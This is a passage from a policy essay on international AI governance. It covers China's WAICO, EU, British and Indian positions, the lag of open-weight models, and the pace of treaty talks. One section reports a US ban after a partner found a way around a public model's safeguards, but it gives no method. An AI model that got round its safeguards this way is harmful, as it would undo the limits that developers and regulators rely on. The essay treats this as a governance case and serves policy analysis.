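The incident channel with Beijing fits this position because it gives no third country a vote. A laboratory that only published methods and results might be acceptable for the same reason. But according to the Center on International Cooperation, Kratsios also warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The administration would therefore probably want a guarantee that the laboratory could not later gain more powers.

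### China and its new organisation

China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, told the same meeting that the world needed a consensus-based governance system, with technical standards and emergency measures, as soon as possible, according to the Russian news site CNews (2026). He accused "certain major Powers" of using monopoly to keep their technological edge. According to dpa-AFX, he said exclusive groupings would lead to fragmented technical standards and incompatible systems. This is a good practical point, since a developer facing two rival standards would have to pay for two sets of tests.

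Consensus also protects China, because any state can block a decision and China can support a global system without risking being outvoted. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within the UN framework. China's absence from the September Call is therefore harder to explain than Washington's, since the signatories wanted a UN institution. China may dislike their request that developers give independent evaluators enough access.

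China proposed its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 (Gokce, 2026, *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai*). The news site Arab48 lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries. That adds up to 28, so the list presumably leaves out China.

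WAICO will be an independent intergovernmental body with its headquarters in Shanghai. The Shanghai government's *Agreement signed to establish World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists its general aims of promoting cooperation and keeping AI beneficial, safe and fair. It mentions no testing programme, penalties or date for entry into force, so WAICO does not yet appear to be a rival laboratory.

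It still has something to offer developing countries. The day after the signing, President Xi Jinping announced 5,000 AI training places for them and cooperation with the African Union, the Arab League and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, according to InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026). He also said AI should remain under human control and opposed defining national security too broadly.

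WAICO is unlikely to gain power over its members' developers. Russia, a founding member, told the Security Council that each state should decide on its own controls and that any dialogue should be between governments and by consensus, Xinhua reports. This is close to the American position on who decides. WAICO members can still join other groups. Kazakhstan, another founding member, is among the signatories of the September Call listed by Hindustan Times.

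### The European Union, Britain and India

The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, thinks the AI Act is enough to deal with rogue AI systems. But on 29 September she said the EU would keep pushing for an international agreement despite American opposition and would apply its own rules in the meantime, according to the Armenian news site Mitk (2026). She argues that good regulation helps innovation because people have to trust a technology before they use it. According to *EU technology chief warns of AI losing human control* (Cakirtekin, 2026), she also says international companies already take European rules into account, so Europe helps set the standards.

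Britain wants to be an "honest broker". Prime Minister Andy Burnham has offered to draw up a single set of global principles and standards for frontier AI and make this the main focus of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. The G20 is a good place to try because its members include the United States, China, India and the EU, and three of WAICO's founders (Brazil, Indonesia and Russia). But the G20 decides by consensus and its statements have no legal force, so Britain is more likely to get agreement on principles than on limits. China may also doubt the neutrality of a broker whose own institute lost access to new models in September because the United States objected.

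India signed neither the September Call nor the Paris Call, but in November it joined the American-led San Francisco Declaration on supply chains. Hindustan Times' *San Francisco Declaration* (2026) describes the declaration as an effort to protect critical minerals, chip design and energy networks. In February, India and the United States had promised a global approach to AI "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation", according to The Straits Times' *AI summit statement delayed a day to ‘maximise’ signatories*.

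Indian officials have also worried about losing access to American models. *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, a column in The Indian Express by a defence and technology adviser, suggests what India might ask for in return for joining a global system. It argues that India should join any open framework but make its support for oversight conditional on fair access to computing power and models, and that Indian evaluators should help design the tests. This is one adviser's opinion and not government policy, but it would be reasonable for other states to accept these terms.

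### States without frontier developers

Interest in AI is no longer limited to countries that build it. According to the Center on International Cooperation, 128 of 194 speeches in the General Assembly's 2026 debate mentioned AI, up from five in 2022. At the conference where China presented WAICO, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that "every nation needs a seat at the table" (KBC, *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026).

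The September Call was right to ask for trusted evaluation in every region. Australia has no frontier developer, but a break-in happened there, and the Network's multilingual tests depended on people who knew the languages. But these states need a larger role than Kenya had in those tests, since there is no record that Kenya ran a model.

Giving dozens of governments copies of a model's weights would make theft much more likely. A laboratory could instead give them a real say by letting them vote on which risks to study and letting their evaluators rerun some of the tests inside its secure site.

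### When the host state closes access

Many of these governments depend on models that the US government can block them from using. In June 2026, it banned foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using two of the company's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable is a version of Mythos with extra safeguards for public use. According to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026), the government said that a trusted partner, which CNN identified as Amazon, had found a way around those safeguards that gave Fable the abilities of Mythos. Anthropic replied that the bypass was simple and that other public models had similar weaknesses. Outsiders could hardly tell who was right because there was no agreed test of how serious a bypass was.

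The government first let Anthropic restore Mythos to American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, reportedly about 100 of them (Engadget, *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models*, 2026). On 30 June it lifted the controls on both Mythos and Fable, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and address them. OpenAI, which had accepted similar limits on GPT-5.6, said that such a process should not become the long-term default.

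The suspension seems inconsistent with Kratsios's promise of "permissionless innovation", since Anthropic needed permission to serve its customers. It also worried India, which raised the danger of an AI "kill switch" with American officials that month. S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at India's IT ministry, said the officials had assured India that access would not be cut off once provided (Seth, 2026, *US assures India over AI 'kill switch'*). Washington could keep that promise and still withhold the next model, as it did with Britain in September.

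The ban applied to people by nationality, so an international laboratory would have had to stop its foreign staff from working on the two models, even if it were in California. A treaty could exempt accredited evaluators from such bans. With that exemption, evaluators could have checked whether Fable's weakness was worse than the weaknesses of other public models while Fable's customers waited.

### Four months ahead of open-weight models

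Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months. A standard that covered only closed models would therefore control access to a new ability only briefly. Suppose it required tests before the release of any closed model that could break into a hospital's network. If a closed model gained that ability on 1 January, people could probably download an open-weight model that had it by about 1 May.

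The standard would never become entirely useless, because closed models keep improving, but it would cover only the latest four months of progress. Slow tests would also reduce the time a developer had to sell its model before a free equivalent appeared. A one-month wait for results would leave three months of sales, and with a five-month wait the free model would reach the public first.

The four-month gap is an average and will be wider for some abilities than for others. It might also grow if the standard delayed closed models, because some open-weight developers train on the output of closed ones.

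A short lead can still be valuable. Software companies could use four months to repair flaws that a new model finds, which is consistent with the decision to give Mythos to infrastructure defenders first. The same lead would help much less against biological weapons, since developing and distributing a vaccine usually takes far longer.

Extending the standard to open-weight models would require testing them before release, because nobody can recall the copies afterwards. It would also require cooperation from China, whose open-weight models already power applications across Asia, Africa and Latin America, according to the column in The Indian Express. Strict rules for American models alone could push customers towards Chinese ones. Hugging Face's co-founder, Clément Delangue, told the Security Council that his company had used a Chinese model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents because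 comparable American tools had more restrictions.

### The speed of negotiation

The UN's talks on cyber security are a discouraging precedent. Government experts first met in 2004 and took until 2015 to produce 11 voluntary norms, such as not attacking critical infrastructure. The next round of talks deadlocked in 2017 over self-defence and the laws of war. In 2018 the General Assembly split the work between a Russian-sponsored group open to every member and an American-backed group of experts. Both reaffirmed the 11 norms in 2021. A permanent UN body has since taken over from the Russian-sponsored group, but the norms are still voluntary.

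Other negotiations have moved much faster:

| Negotiation | Start and result | Time taken | Number of four-month open-weight lags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear accident warnings | Chernobyl, April 1986; treaty adopted, September 1986 | 5 months | About 1 |
| WAICO | Proposed July 2025; signed July 2026 | 12 months | 3 |
| Ban on anti-personnel mines | Talks launched October 1996; signed December 1997 | 14 months | 3.5 |
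| UN cyber norms | First meeting 2004; norms agreed 2015 | About 11 years | About 33 |

If negotiators set a capability threshold on their first day at the level of the best closed model, open-weight models would reach it after four months. Even if the negotiators worked as fast as WAICO's founders, nobody would sign for another eight months. This is another reason to let a technical committee set the threshold.

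They could also start with a narrow subject. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed to the Security Council that countries begin with agreements they could all support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). The cyber talks suggest that even such a ban could stall if states tried to settle how it applied in war.

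### Concentrated power, capture and premature rules

Some people object to international control whichever states take part, partly because they fear it would concentrate power. If one authority could stop any model anywhere, whoever gained influence over that authority would have enormous power, and a developer could not escape a bad decision by moving abroad. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in February that centralising AI in one company or country "could lead to ruin". An international monopoly might be just as dangerous.

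Supporters of international cooperation share this fear. Yoshua Bengio told the Security Council that concentrated power was one of three major threats, along with catastrophic misuse and loss of control. The June suspension showed that one national government can already cut off users around the world. The objection is much more persuasive against a monopoly laboratory such as MAGIC than against a laboratory that only tests models and publishes results, which would have far less power.

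Another worry is that large companies would write the rules to suit themselves. *Global summit calls for secure, trustworthy, robust AI* (Free Malaysia Today, 2026) quotes Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research group, who thought the wide support for the New Delhi statement, especially from the United States, showed that its agenda was "AI-industry approved". Altman and Amodei have since asked the Security Council for common standards, which large companies can afford more easily. A $4 million test costs 0.04 per cent of revenue for a company with $10 billion in revenue and 8 per cent for one with $50 million.

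A laboratory could charge companies in proportion to revenue and give votes only to governments. It couldn't exclude companies altogether, because they have the models and much of the expertise. Keeping the rules national wouldn't prevent capture either, since a company can lobby its own government. International bodies are harder to lobby because a company has to persuade several governments, but easier because fewer journalists and voters watch them. Publishing the companies' submissions would help with this lack of scrutiny.

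Kratsios's remark about understanding raises a further objection, that governments would set rules before the science is settled. METR's three scores for one model show how unsettled it is. Companies that had built their procedures around a bad threshold might also resist replacing it. These are good reasons to start with test methods and incident reports, and to let every limit expire after, say, two years unless governments renew it. They don't justify having no rules at all, because governments act before the science is settled anyway, as the American government did when it suspended Fable without an agreed measure of how dangerous the bypass was.

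### Standards without the United States and China

Smaller groups of states have sometimes set standards for companies whose governments never joined. Apple began using USB-C charging ports in iPhones worldwide in September 2023, before the EU required them in new phones from the end of 2024. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models, although Meta refused. These cases support Virkkunen's claim that international companies take account of European rules.

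Software is easier to vary by region than phones are, though. In 2023, Meta launched its social network Threads in the EU five months after its US launch. An AI developer could release a model late in Europe, or add a filter only for European users. Improvements to the model's weights are more likely to reach everyone, because maintaining two versions costs money. A coalition's test methods would therefore probably spread further than its limits on release.

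The larger danger is that the developers' governments will forbid them to comply. A coalition with enough customers can put pressure on a company, but it can't easily make the company disobey its own government. In 2012 the EU began charging airlines for the carbon emissions of flights to and from Europe. China barred its airlines from taking part without permission, and the US Congress passed a law that let the government stop American airlines from complying. The EU suspended the charge for flights to and from other continents before the first payments were due. The US government could similarly forbid American developers to give a coalition's laboratory their unreleased models.

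The mine ban shows what a coalition can achieve without such power. Canada led the talks, and 122 states signed the treaty in December 1997 without the United States, China or Russia. The trade in mines largely stopped, and the United States restricted its own use for many years. But five European states that border Russia have withdrawn from the treaty since 2025. States might also abandon limits on AI if they thought a rival was preparing to use it against them.

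The column in The Indian Express warns that a system without China would become a "Western club" and lead to a parallel Chinese bloc. WAICO could be the start of that bloc. A coalition could reduce the risk by developing its test methods through ISO, where China has a vote, and by letting Chinese developers bring their models to its laboratory on the same terms as everyone else. The coalition would still have no way to test the models that American and Chinese companies keep for their own use, or those that the two countries' armed forces build.
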